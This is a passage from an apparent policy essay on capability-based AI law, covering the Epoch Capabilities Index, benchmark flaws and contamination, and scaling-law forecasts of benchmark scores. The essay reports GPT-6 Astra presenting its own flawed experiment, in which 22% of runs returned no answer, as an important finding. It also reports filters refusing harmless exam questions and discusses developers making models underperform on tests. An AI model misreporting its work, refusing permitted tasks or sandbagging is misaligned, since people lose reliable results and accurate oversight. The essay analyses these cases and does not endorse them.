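C is the model's capability, its score on the index. D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. When C equals D, the model's expected score on the benchmark is 50%, and the slope determines how quickly that score changes around this point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but a model must gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has the steeper slope.

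A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by searching for the values that best fit the available scores. Suppose model X has been scored only on an easy benchmark, model Y only on a hard one, and model Z on both. For simplicity, assume both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1 and the easy one has a difficulty of 140.

- Z scores 82% on the easy benchmark, which puts its capability at about 155.
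- Z scores 38% on the hard one, so the difficulty of that benchmark must be about 160.
- X scored 73% on the easy benchmark, which puts it at 150.
- Y scored 50% on the hard one, which puts it at 160.

Y is therefore ten points ahead of X. With many overlapping models, the index can link tests and models that are years apart. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fitted 179 models and 38 benchmarks using 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the number in a complete table. Epoch AI's *Overview* now lists 41 benchmarks.

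The raw numbers have no natural units, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places everything else relative to them. It also publishes a 90% interval for each of the other models. A law could use the index to set a fixed threshold, such as "at least 150", meaning at least as capable as GPT-5, or one that moves with the frontier, such as "within ten points of the best model".

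There is good evidence that such indices measure something real. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compared Epoch AI's index with a capability measure built from different benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But even with a correlation that high across models ranging from weak to excellent, the two measures could still rank two similarly capable models differently.

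A model's score can also change after its release, because Epoch AI refits the index as new results arrive. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Claude Fable 5.1 an overall score of 164, while Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief* of October 23, put it at 166. Under a law with a threshold of 165, Anthropic's duties would have depended on which edition of the index applied. A statute could deal with this by naming a dated edition and specifying how long a classification lasts.

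### When the tests are too easy or badly made

Even the hardest benchmarks become saturated. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues counted FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of mathematics problems, among their most challenging benchmarks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announces a model released in September 2026, reports that the model scored 98% on it, 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench.

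Under the European proposal's rule, a benchmark on which the best three models all score 98% isn't saturated, because they are still two points below the maximum. Those two points may come largely from questions with wrong answers in the key. The proposal lets the regulator lower the assumed maximum in such cases, and the regulator would probably have to do so often. The four-benchmark formula also has a maximum score of 4.90, which a model would get with perfect marks, and o3-mini had already scored 3.11 in early 2025.

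As with a single benchmark, this is mainly a problem for a relative line, which has to rank the models at the ceiling.

Epoch AI's scale has no maximum, but the index still needs tests that the best models sometimes fail. By its equation, a model at 166 should get 98.7% on ARC-AGI and a model at 170 should get 99.4%, a difference that a few bad questions could hide. Epoch AI therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, after adjusting them so that random guessing counts as zero. Ho and colleagues think the index probably overestimates the difficulty of new, hard benchmarks at first, because hardly any model has done well on them yet.

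A benchmark's reputation doesn't guarantee that it is well made. The European proposal suggests a minimum of 100 citations as one sign of acceptance, but people also cite flawed tests. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026, it verified one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four. Even simple questions are hard to write well. After removing questions that too many people got wrong, Kelly and colleagues checked the remaining 251 groups of questions and discarded 115 for problems such as ambiguous wording, errors in the answer key or unreliable grading.

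### Training on the test

Contamination occurs when a model has seen the test questions in training, so a high score may reflect memory instead of ability. It can happen by accident, because developers train on text from the internet, where public benchmarks spread. Developers can also tune a model to do well on a particular kind of test. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compare this with teaching a high school student to the SAT.

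The European proposal has difficulty here because it is meant to let developers test their own models, which requires publishing every question. It would forbid training on the test questions and rely on statistical checks and whistleblowers to catch violations. It also suggests that the authority could hold hidden test sets. Kelly and colleagues similarly keep 432 of their 544 questions private and publish the other 112.

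Whether a law covers a model should depend on the model's score on the private questions. Developers could use the public questions to estimate where their model will fall, and the authority could then run the private ones. This costs the regulator money and gives companies less certainty than self-assessment would, but a score that a model can reach by memorising answers is a poor basis for a legal decision. Combining scores from several benchmarks offers only limited protection against memorisation. In the Joint Research Centre formula, ten extra points on one contaminated benchmark raise the combined score by 0.20 to 0.33, several times the gap between Mistral Large and GPT-4o.

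### Scores that developers withhold or push down

Since a lower score brings fewer duties, a developer might train its model to do badly on the chosen tests, run them carelessly or publish only the results that suit it.

Hobbhahn and colleagues expect reputation to discourage this, since customers take a low score as a sign of a poor product. That is a fair point about public products, but not about a model a company keeps for its own use. Their stronger safeguard is that if the regulator gets a much better result with the developer's own stated method, the regulator's result counts.

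To save money, the proposal tests models in stages. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro would be excluded without taking the other tests (the study's thresholds are only illustrative). This makes evasion easier, because a developer needs to fail only one cheap test. A model with 60% on MMLU-Pro, 80% on GPQA-diamond, 90% on MATH-level-5 and 97% on HumanEval would have a combined score of 2.92, far above GPT-4o, but the authority would not calculate that score because the model failed the first test. The authority could address this by running all the tests on a random sample of the failing models.

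Epoch AI's index can score a model that is missing some benchmark results, and it adjusts for how hard each benchmark is. But it can't correct for a developer publishing only the benchmarks on which its model is unusually good or bad. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-Bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A developer whose model had similarly uneven results could raise or lower its index score by choosing which results to release.

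Scores can also be missing when nobody is hiding them. In a discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI's staff say that they give priority to testing frontier models, so smaller models have patchier coverage. This is a problem for a law meant to address small, efficient models. A regulator that can order a complete set of tests can fill these gaps, and would then need the index's ability to handle missing scores mainly for comparing new models with old ones.

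According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI, the index uses the best score that a model has achieved on each benchmark under any settings. This does help against careless testing, because a weak result from the developer has no effect once someone else gets a better one.

### A narrow skill behind a middling score

Neither measure tests how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon, so specialist training in virology would barely change a small model's combined score. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may score low on the index despite being very capable in their own field.

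Even among general models, the ranking depends on the subject. Lee puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 has 167 and GPT-6 Astra 164. A threshold of 165 would cover only GPT-6 Astra if it used the overall score and only Fable 5.1 if it used the software score.

Several groups have tried using more than one number. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates four abilities for each model from the same kind of data. Such estimates are less suited to legal use because a statistical method finds whatever abilities best explain the scores, and there is no reason for any of them to match a danger a legislature has in mind.

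Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) start from the abilities instead. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, also written for the Joint Research Centre, covers whether a model is general-purpose at all, which is a different legal question. They test four areas of thinking, such as comprehension and quantitative reasoning, and compare ways of combining the results, including the ordinary average and the harmonic mean, which a single low score pulls down sharply.

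That makes sense if the law is meant to cover models with all-round ability, but it can miss dangerous ones. A model that scores 95 in biology and 30 in each of three other areas has an ordinary average of 46 and a harmonic mean of 36, so both measures would rank it below a harmless model that scores 50 in everything. A rule meant to catch dangerous skills should use the highest relevant score, which is the reason for having a separate safety trigger of the kind Vanschoren proposed.

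Refusals can distort the result too. When Claude Opus 5.5 took *Humanity's First Exam*, safety filters blocked 1.6% of its answers, although the questions were harmless. Kelly and colleagues counted the blocked answers as failures because they think models should not refuse such basic tasks. The filters should be off when capability is measured for legal purposes, as they should be in tests of dangerous abilities.

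### Repeated tries and real work

Two studies from November 2026 show how much a single accuracy figure can leave out, even with clean tests and honest developers.

*Humanity's First Exam* consists of 136 groups of four closely related questions. The questions are short tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues asked each of 18 models every question six times. They then calculated how often a model would get a whole group right if it had to answer each of the four questions correctly four times, for 16 correct answers in all.

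| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points when scoring requires consistency across 16 answers. Part of the wider gap is arithmetic, since small error rates add up over repeated answers. The exam also exaggerates the models' weaknesses, because it includes only questions that some model had already failed, and about three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images. On single tries, the best models beat the 90.8% scored by people who took the original questions.

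The result still matters for a legal test, because a law has to specify which kind of success it means. The Joint Research Centre procedure uses average accuracy, the single-try figure, which suits neither of the dangers legislatures usually have in mind. A hacker who can check whether an attack worked needs only one success, and a model that succeeds one time in five has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten independent tries. A model that has to run a long operation without supervision must make few mistakes. The tests for these two dangers should therefore report different figures.

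The rule also has to specify the model's reasoning effort. When Kelly and colleagues raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's effort from low to maximum, its consistency score rose from 35.3% to 67.6%. A statute that named the benchmark but not the effort level would let the developer choose between those results.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, Epoch AI, 2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. People graded the work against the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Claude Fable 5.2 met 82% of that standard on average and GPT-6.2 Astra met 65%, although the two models are roughly level at the top of the Capabilities Index. None of the six fully met the standard on any task.

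An earlier round of the same project shows what 65% means. *We tried to automate Epoch* reports that GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low in a pilot experiment that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A supervisor would have sent the work back no matter how many other items on the grading list it satisfied.

The two November studies rank GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 in opposite orders. Astra is almost 19 points ahead on consistent answers to simple questions and 17 points behind on research work. The 17-point difference comes from one organisation's tasks and is not precise. The October round had only 11 tasks, and the leading Claude and GPT models tied at 65%.

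The tie on the index may do little harm to decisions about coverage, since any frontier law should include both models. It would do more harm if regulators used the index to decide how much testing each model needs or to choose between two models near the threshold. They would then need to look at the separate benchmark results, and a company just below the threshold should expect them to ask for more than its index score.

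## Predicting benchmark scores from smaller models

Under a capability threshold, a developer that needs to know before training whether the law will cover its model has to forecast the model's score. It starts by training a ladder, a series of small models trained in the same way with increasing amounts of compute. It can then estimate how much compute it would take to reach the threshold, either by predicting the loss and converting it into a score or by fitting a curve directly to the scores.

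### Going through loss

The two-step method begins with a loss fit, a scaling law for loss like those of Kaplan, Hoffmann and their colleagues. In the version that *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes, the loss comes from the benchmark's own questions and measures how improbable the model finds the correct answers:

L = E + A × C^(−α)

This loss can fall steadily while the model's score stays at the guessing rate, so even weak models provide a trend. The score fit then turns loss into a benchmark score with an S-shaped curve:

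S = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here g is the score from blind guessing, L₀ is the loss at which a model scores halfway between guessing and perfect, and k sets how steep the curve is. The constants hold for one family of models and one benchmark, so a developer must refit them for each new benchmark.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the loss fit is L = 0.5 + (C/10^22)^(−0.1). The benchmark has four options per question, so g is 0.25, and the score fit gives k = 10 and L₀ = 1.1.

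| Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 1.50 | 26% |
| 10^23 | 1.29 | 34% |
| 10^24 | 1.13 | 57% |
| 10^25 | 1.00 | 80% |
| 10^26 | 0.90 | 91% |

To find the crossing point for a legal line at 70%, the developer works backwards:

- A score of 70% is (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.6 of the way from guessing to perfect.
- The loss that gives this score is 1.1 − ln(0.6/0.4) / 10, or about 1.06.
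- The compute that gives this loss is 10^22 × (1.06 − 0.5)^(−10), or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Small errors in the predicted loss can cause large errors in the compute forecast. If the true loss were 0.02 (about 2%) higher than the fit at every level of compute, the model would score 66% at the point where it was predicted to reach 70%. It would need 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP to reach 70%, which is 44% more than forecast.

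The score fit has a different weakness. If the largest model in the ladder used 10^23 FLOP, the developer has seen scores only up to 34% and has to guess where the curve steepens and flattens. Results from stronger models would show this, but a company at the frontier may not have any.

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to small models trained on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. They predict a model's loss using its number of parameters and number of training tokens as separate inputs, because total compute alone no longer determines the loss.

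### Fitting the score directly

The direct method leaves out loss and fits an S-curve to the scores. With x standing for the base-10 logarithm of training compute, the curve is

S = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(−b(x − x₀)))

The slope b sets how much a tenfold increase in compute helps, and x₀ marks the halfway point. If p is the legal line after the correction for guessing (0.6 in the example), the crossing point is

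x = x₀ + ln(p / (1 − p)) / b

An outsider can do this with published scores and compute estimates, whereas the two-step method needs the probabilities a model gives to correct answers, which companies often do not publish.

A team at Apple uses a different curve. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, correct the score for guessing, call the result Q and fit

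−ln Q = A / C^α

Suppose a model trained with 10^23 FLOP scores 52.6% on a four-option test. Its Q is 0.37 and −ln Q is 1. A threshold of 70% corresponds to a Q of 0.6, for which −ln Q is 0.51. If α is 0.2, the developer needs (1/0.51)^5 times the compute, about 29 times as much, to reach the threshold. That is 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

Similar formulas can predict how often a model succeeds when it gets several tries, as it would if a hacker were using it. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) fits separate constants for each number of tries. Krajewski and colleagues put compute and the number of tries into one equation. On programming problems, its predictions for larger models or more tries were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points.

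The direct method uses only one fit, so it avoids combining an error in the predicted loss with an error in converting that loss to a benchmark score. But if all the smaller models still score at chance, there is no trend to extrapolate.

### The forecasts for GPT-4 and Llama 3

The best-known early success is OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's final loss, described in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a power law with a constant term to the losses of smaller models, measured on its own codebase, which was not in the training data. Each of those models used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run began, without using any partial results, and the final loss was very close to it.

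OpenAI also used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how well GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The report shows a close match for the third-easiest group and describes the predictions for four other groups as almost as good. On the easiest group, GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

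OpenAI excluded the hardest problems because its small models solved them too rarely for it to estimate a success rate. Excluding them is reasonable in an experiment, but a legislature may care most about the tasks that only the next model will be able to do.

A statute would probably use a model's average score, but OpenAI predicted the average logarithm of the model's success rate on each problem. Suppose one model always solves one problem and solves another a quarter of the time, while a second model solves each of them half the time. Both models have the same average logarithm, but their average scores are 62.5% and 50%. Even a perfect forecast of OpenAI's measure could therefore leave a company unsure whether its model would score above a 60% threshold.

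Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a two-step forecast of how the company's 405-billion-parameter flagship would score on ARC Challenge, a benchmark of multiple-choice school science questions unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles. Meta trained smaller models with between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP and extended the trend in their loss to the flagship's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, 3,800 times the most compute used for any of the smaller models. The forecast was only slightly below the flagship's actual score.

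Only the loss fit had to extrapolate that far. For the score fit, Meta added its older Llama 2 models, the largest of which used about a fiftieth of the flagship's compute. These models provided data at higher scores than the small models reached.

The benchmark was also close to its ceiling. After fine-tuning, the flagship scored 96.9% on ARC Challenge and the 70-billion-parameter model scored 94.8%. Any sensible forecast would have been within a few points of the actual score, but a few points can represent a large difference in compute when scores are this close to the ceiling.

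### From points to months

Whether an error of a few points matters depends on how much compute it takes to gain those points. Owen's *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024) studied eleven model architectures whose training runs covered five powers of ten in compute. When Owen predicted scores for ten times as much compute, the average error was 6 points for the combined score on BIG-Bench Hard, an average over 23 difficult tasks, and 18 points for individual tasks in the larger BIG-Bench collection.

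Averaging helps because a forecast that is too high on one task can offset one that is too low on another. If the errors were independent, averaging over 23 tasks would shrink an 18-point error to less than 4 points. The 18-point and 6-point errors come from different sets of tasks, so the comparison is rough, but the 6-point error suggests that some mistakes affect many tasks at once.

Take the direct S-curve with a guessing floor of 25%, a slope of 1.5 per tenfold increase in compute and a legal line at 70%. At the line, the score rises at a rate of

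0.75 × 1.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.27

or 27 points for each tenfold increase. Six points are therefore worth about 0.22 of a power of ten, a factor of 1.7. Eighteen points are worth about 0.67, a factor of 4.6.

If the compute used in the largest training runs grows 4.5-fold a year, close to Epoch AI's historical estimate, it rises by about 0.65 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, a 6-point error moves the crossing point by about four months, and an 18-point error moves it by about a year.

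Because the S-curve bends, overestimates and underestimates have slightly different effects. The table shows exact values from the curve for a developer who forecasts a score of 70%. It assumes that the curve has the right shape but is in the wrong position.

| Actual score | Error in the forecast | True crossing point | Difference in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64% | 6 points too high | 1.6 times the forecast compute | 4 months later |
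| 76% | 6 points too low | 1/1.7 of the forecast compute | 4 months earlier |
| 52% | 18 points too high | 4.5 times the forecast compute | 12 months later |
| 88% | 18 points too low | 1/6.8 of the forecast compute | 15 months earlier |

Underestimates are the more serious problem for a regulator. In the last row, a company could use a sixth of the compute forecast to reach the threshold and still train a model above it. An overestimate of the same size would make the company prepare for its duties a year too early.

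The conversion from points to months also depends on where the legislature puts the line. Near the top of the curve, each further point takes more compute. With a line at 90%, a forecast that is 6 points too low puts the crossing point about a year too late instead of four months. A forecast of 95% for a model that scores 97% is off by more than six months, so Meta's small error on ARC Challenge is weak evidence of how well it could have predicted a crossing point. A legislature that has to rely on forecasts should choose a benchmark on which the line falls in the steep middle of the curve.

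When compute grows more slowly, the same error in a forecast score causes a larger error in the date when models are predicted to reach a threshold. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a forecast 6 points too high puts that date off by six and a half months, and one 18 points too high puts it off by 20 months. These figures don't account for better algorithms, which can help models reach the threshold sooner even if compute doesn't grow.

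### Using other companies' models

Most developers have only a few models of their own to fit a curve to, and a regulator has none. Pooling models from many developers provides far more data points, but two companies can get very different benchmark scores from the same compute.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, deal with this by separating capability from compute. They collected 77 models from 21 families and reduced each one's results on standard benchmarks to three capability scores, using principal component analysis. With a single capability score, the idea comes down to two equations:

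capability = a + b × log C

score on a new task = an S-curve in capability

The constants a and b differ between model families because some developers get more from their compute, but the S-curve is the same for all families. A regulator could therefore fit the curve for a particular task using one company's models and then apply it to another company's model.

To test this, Ruan and colleagues usually fitted their curves to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, and predicted the scores of the 30 larger ones. They chose four tasks on which earlier researchers had reported sudden jumps in ability, including unscrambling words and three-digit subtraction. For the two arithmetic tasks, they cut the compute limit by three quarters because too many of the smaller models already scored almost perfectly. Curves based on capability predicted the larger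 models' scores much better than curves based on training compute.

They also tried two benchmarks for agents, which complete tasks over many steps. They held back the top tenth of models on each, including GPT-4, and predicted their scores from weaker models. The predictions were accurate even though the best model in the fit was more than 10 points behind. Programming ability, as measured by HumanEval, had a large weight in the predictions for both benchmarks.

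Ruan and colleagues published their fitted curves in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 models, most of them new, including Llama 3.1 405B. That model had used about 450 times as much compute as the largest model in the usual fit. They report that the predictions held up on the four tasks. This is the most convincing test because the curves were published beforehand, whereas researchers can otherwise choose a method after seeing the results.

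These forecasts predict a model's score on a harder task from its results on standard benchmarks, so the model must already exist. A law that needs notice before training therefore can't rely on them alone, because the developer must also extrapolate how capability grows with compute in its own model family. The method is more immediately useful to a regulator who has a new model's ordinary scores and wants to know whether an expensive test is worth running.

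A regulator might also want to know how well a model trained with a given amount of compute could perform in the hands of a skilled developer. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimate this from several thousand models whose weights anyone can download. For each of six benchmarks, they fit an S-curve that should lie above 98% of models' scores. At 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, the curves reach 54% on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark, 56% on MMLU-Pro and 83% on a test of following instructions.

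They then fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it against models from the next three months. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of 98%. New models kept scoring above the curve in mathematics and, to a lesser extent, in following instructions. A regulator who based a compute threshold on a mathematics score would therefore have to revise it more often than one who used a test of knowledge.

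This tested whether the curve stays valid over time, not whether it can predict larger models, because Zhang and colleagues compared only models in the range of compute that both periods covered. Three months is also short compared with how long a statute usually stays in force. The curve still suits a compute threshold better than an average would, because half of all developers might beat the average.

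### How accurate the newer methods are

Several teams have tested these methods again since 2025, and the best results are clearly better than Owen's.

Krajewski and colleagues trained models at 48 levels of compute with a single set of methods and tested them on 12 benchmarks. They fitted their curves to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The direct power law missed by 1.5 to 2 points on average, depending on the comparison. The two-step method missed by 4.4 points with a straight line from loss to score and 4.7 with an S-curve. On the invented S-curve above, an error of 2 points at the legal line corresponds to about six weeks, and an error of 4.5 points to three months.

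They blame the gap on errors that build up from one step to the next. On ARC Challenge, the two-step S-curve fitted the small models better than one of the direct formulas did but gave worse predictions for the large ones. A regulator should therefore ask a company how well its method predicted the scores of models that were not used to fit it, since a close match to past results can be misleading.

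The direct power law also predicted scores on individual benchmarks well. Its error ranged from half a point on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Owen's 18-point error on single tasks probably arose in part because he had to combine data on models from different developers.

Krajewski and colleagues at Apple also tested their method under favorable conditions. They left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, because the results were noisy. When they trained models on general web text instead, the models did no better than chance on mathematics and programming, so the curves for those subjects would have been useless. They also warn that they have no reliable margins of error for individual predictions, which a company close to a legal threshold would need more than an average error.

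Tests on Delphi, a series of openly available models trained with up to 10^23 FLOP, cover much longer jumps. Marin's *About Delphi* reports that the team that built the models registered a forecast of the largest one's loss in advance, using 1/300 of that model's compute. The forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss. In the first invented example, an error of that size would move the crossing point by about 4%.

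Other ways of fitting the same ladder do much worse. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several methods on Delphi's seven largest runs. A formula like Chinchilla's, fitted to the smaller runs, missed the loss by 0.149 on average. A machine-learning model trained to correct that formula's errors reduced the average error to 0.0093. In the invented example, an error of 0.149 could move the crossing point by a factor of 22, and an error of 0.0093 could move it by a factor of less than 1.2. The example is only a rough guide here because the losses in the paper are for ordinary text.

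Predicting a benchmark score from Delphi's loss is harder than predicting the loss itself. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the largest model's GSM8K score, which was 25.9%. Delphi models below 10^22 FLOP solve at most about 2% of the problems. When the researchers used only small models to fit both steps, from compute to loss and from loss to score, the predicted score stayed near zero and was off by 16 to 24 points. The loss was still informative, but no small model had scored well enough to show how the score rises as loss falls.

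Marin solves this by fitting the score curve to stronger models from other developers. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that these models determine the curve's shape. But the Delphi model was close to the steepest part of the curve, where small errors in the predicted loss caused large errors in the predicted score.

Using other companies' results also works only for a developer that is behind. If rivals have already crossed a fixed capability threshold, their scores show the shape of the curve at that level. The first company to approach the threshold has no scores from stronger models to use, and its forecast matters most to a regulator.

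van Adrichem and colleagues get around this by making the test easier. They give the model part of a worked solution and increase the amount in small steps. A model that solves almost nothing unaided may solve a third of the problems with half a solution, and the researchers found that scores rise smoothly as the hints grow. They fit one curve to both compute and hints, then use it to predict the score of a larger model with no hints at all.

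The most accurate version for Delphi uses hints from a stronger model that has seen the solution and influences each word the tested model writes. When fitted to models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP, this curve predicted the GSM8K score at 10^23 FLOP to within 3 points. An ordinary S-curve fitted to the same models predicted a score 13 points too low, and adding models up to 10^22 FLOP reduced the error by only one point.

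The simpler version, which only puts part of the solution into the prompt as a hint, also worked on families of finished models. The ordinary curve, extrapolated from two small Qwen2.5 models, predicted that the 32-billion-parameter version would score almost 100% on a mathematics competition for high school students. That model scored 12%, and the forecast with hints was off by 3 points. Across all families and tests, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

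Random variation in training can make even the better method inaccurate, because two runs with identical settings but different random starting values produce slightly different models. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained most of the small Delphi models three times and averaged the results. Their mean error was 3.3 points, compared with 10.2 points when they used one run at each level of compute. A rule that accepts forecasts should therefore specify how many times a developer must repeat its small runs.

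Hints also require a correct worked solution to every problem, which will be harder to obtain as the problems get harder. The researchers have not tried the method on tests of dangerous abilities or on long agent tasks, and a regulator would need it to work on both to forecast the dangers that laws usually name.

| Test | Increase in compute | What the forecast covered | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
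| Owen | 10-fold | Average over BIG-Bench Hard | 6 points |
| Owen | 10-fold | Single BIG-Bench tasks | 18 points |
| Krajewski and colleagues, direct | Up to 6.7-fold | 12 benchmarks, one at a time | 1.5 to 2 points |
| Krajewski and colleagues, two-step | Up to 6.7-fold | The same 12 benchmarks | 4.4 to 4.7 points |
| van Adrichem and colleagues, ordinary S-curve | 1,000-fold | GSM8K, small models near zero | 13 points |
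| van Adrichem and colleagues, with hints | 1,000-fold | The same test | 3 points |

Other researchers have made forecasts more accurate by changing what they predict or the inputs they use. *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* groups tasks by how their difficulty changes with scale and starts from the groups that behave regularly, much as OpenAI sorted its programming problems. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to continue a model's accuracy curve. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for S-curves fitted to loss. But the network needs the first part of the curve as input, so it can warn a developer only after a training run has begun.

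### The favorable case

The most dependable forecasts average over many tasks, stay within one family of models and cover a short increase in compute. A company planning a run five times larger than its last, with the same data and methods, can therefore reasonably expect to predict an average score to within a few points, which corresponds to a few months near the middle of the curve. It could tell a regulator in advance that a model will probably be far above or far below the threshold, but it could not say on which side a close case will fall.

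A regulator trying to predict when some company will first cross a threshold has a much harder task, because it has to combine data from different model families, guess at methods and look further ahead. The forecasting tests also mostly involve fairly small models. Apple's largest run used about 4 × 10^22 FLOP and Delphi's used 10^23, a thousandth of the American threshold. Llama 3.1 405B is the only model in these tests with published compute above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

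Several of the best results are also for models straight out of pretraining, while a law would test the finished model. Zhang and colleagues found that pretrained models were already close to the best that later training achieved on MMLU-Pro, which depends heavily on knowledge, but far below it in mathematics and instruction following. To forecast the score that would count under the law in those two areas, a developer should give its small models the same later training as the large one before measuring them.

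## Where the predictions fail, and why

A forecast from small models assumes that scores will keep following the curve fitted to those models and that the developer will train and test the large model the same way as the small ones, but both assumptions often fail.

### Sudden jumps

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and collects dozens of examples. OpenAI's GPT-3 models could hardly do three-digit addition and subtraction until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and Google's LaMDA models needed 10^23 FLOP.

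Scores on Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, misled even experts. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one worked example, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the reason. Google's PaLM later beat chance without the design change they had proposed, using about eight times as much compute as GPT-3. A regulator who had extrapolated from GPT-3's flat scores would have predicted that PaLM would fail too.

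Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), traced many of these jumps to the scoring. If a task has L steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and it scores only when every step is right, then

chance of success ≈ p^L

Here is an example with invented numbers for a ten-step task. The error rate on each step halves with every tenfold increase in compute.

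| Training compute (FLOP) | Each step correct | All ten steps correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 20% | 0.00001% |
| 10^22 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 10^23 | 80% | 10.7% |
| 10^24 | 90% | 34.9% |
| 10^25 | 95% | 59.9% |
| 10^26 | 97.5% | 77.6% |

The model trained with 10^22 FLOP already gets most steps right, but on a test of 100 such tasks it would score zero more than half the time. Someone who saw only the final scores would think the ability appeared between 10^22 and 10^23.

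Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the scores improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the all-or-nothing scoring but asked many more questions, even the small models did better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the jumps an earlier researcher had labelled in the BIG-Bench collection occurred under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit only if the correct option is the model's top choice.

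However, the jump still matters for a law that uses the all-or-nothing score. Suppose the law covers models that complete the ten-step task at least half the time. In the example, a model needs to get 93.3% of individual steps right, which takes about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer can forecast this from the step scores of small models, which are more informative than their all-or-nothing scores of zero. But raising the step score to the tenth power magnifies errors. If the developer predicts 95% per step and the model gets 93%, the predicted success rate is 60% and the actual rate is 48%, which is below the law's threshold.

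The formula also assumes that mistakes are independent, which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge is untrue. If mistakes cluster in the same attempts, more attempts will succeed than the formula predicts.

Legislatures can't always switch to scores that give partial credit, because a hacker who gets nine steps out of ten right may still be locked out of the network. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) make the more general point that the measure that matters for policy may itself be all-or-nothing.

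Some jumps also remain when the scoring changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that scores on MMLU and on C-Eval, a second exam benchmark, rose sharply only once a model's loss fell below a certain level. The same pattern appeared when the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, which can rise gradually. Snell and colleagues also saw it on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. These findings are compatible with the 2023 paper, which claims only that some reported jumps were mirages.

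Scoring therefore probably explains most of the published jumps, but a forecaster who knows this still can't always predict when the next one will come. Wei and colleagues had already found that loss improved on six BIG-Bench tasks while the scores stayed near chance. They could tell that the small models were learning, but not how much more the models had to learn before their scores would rise.

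### Probability on the wrong answers

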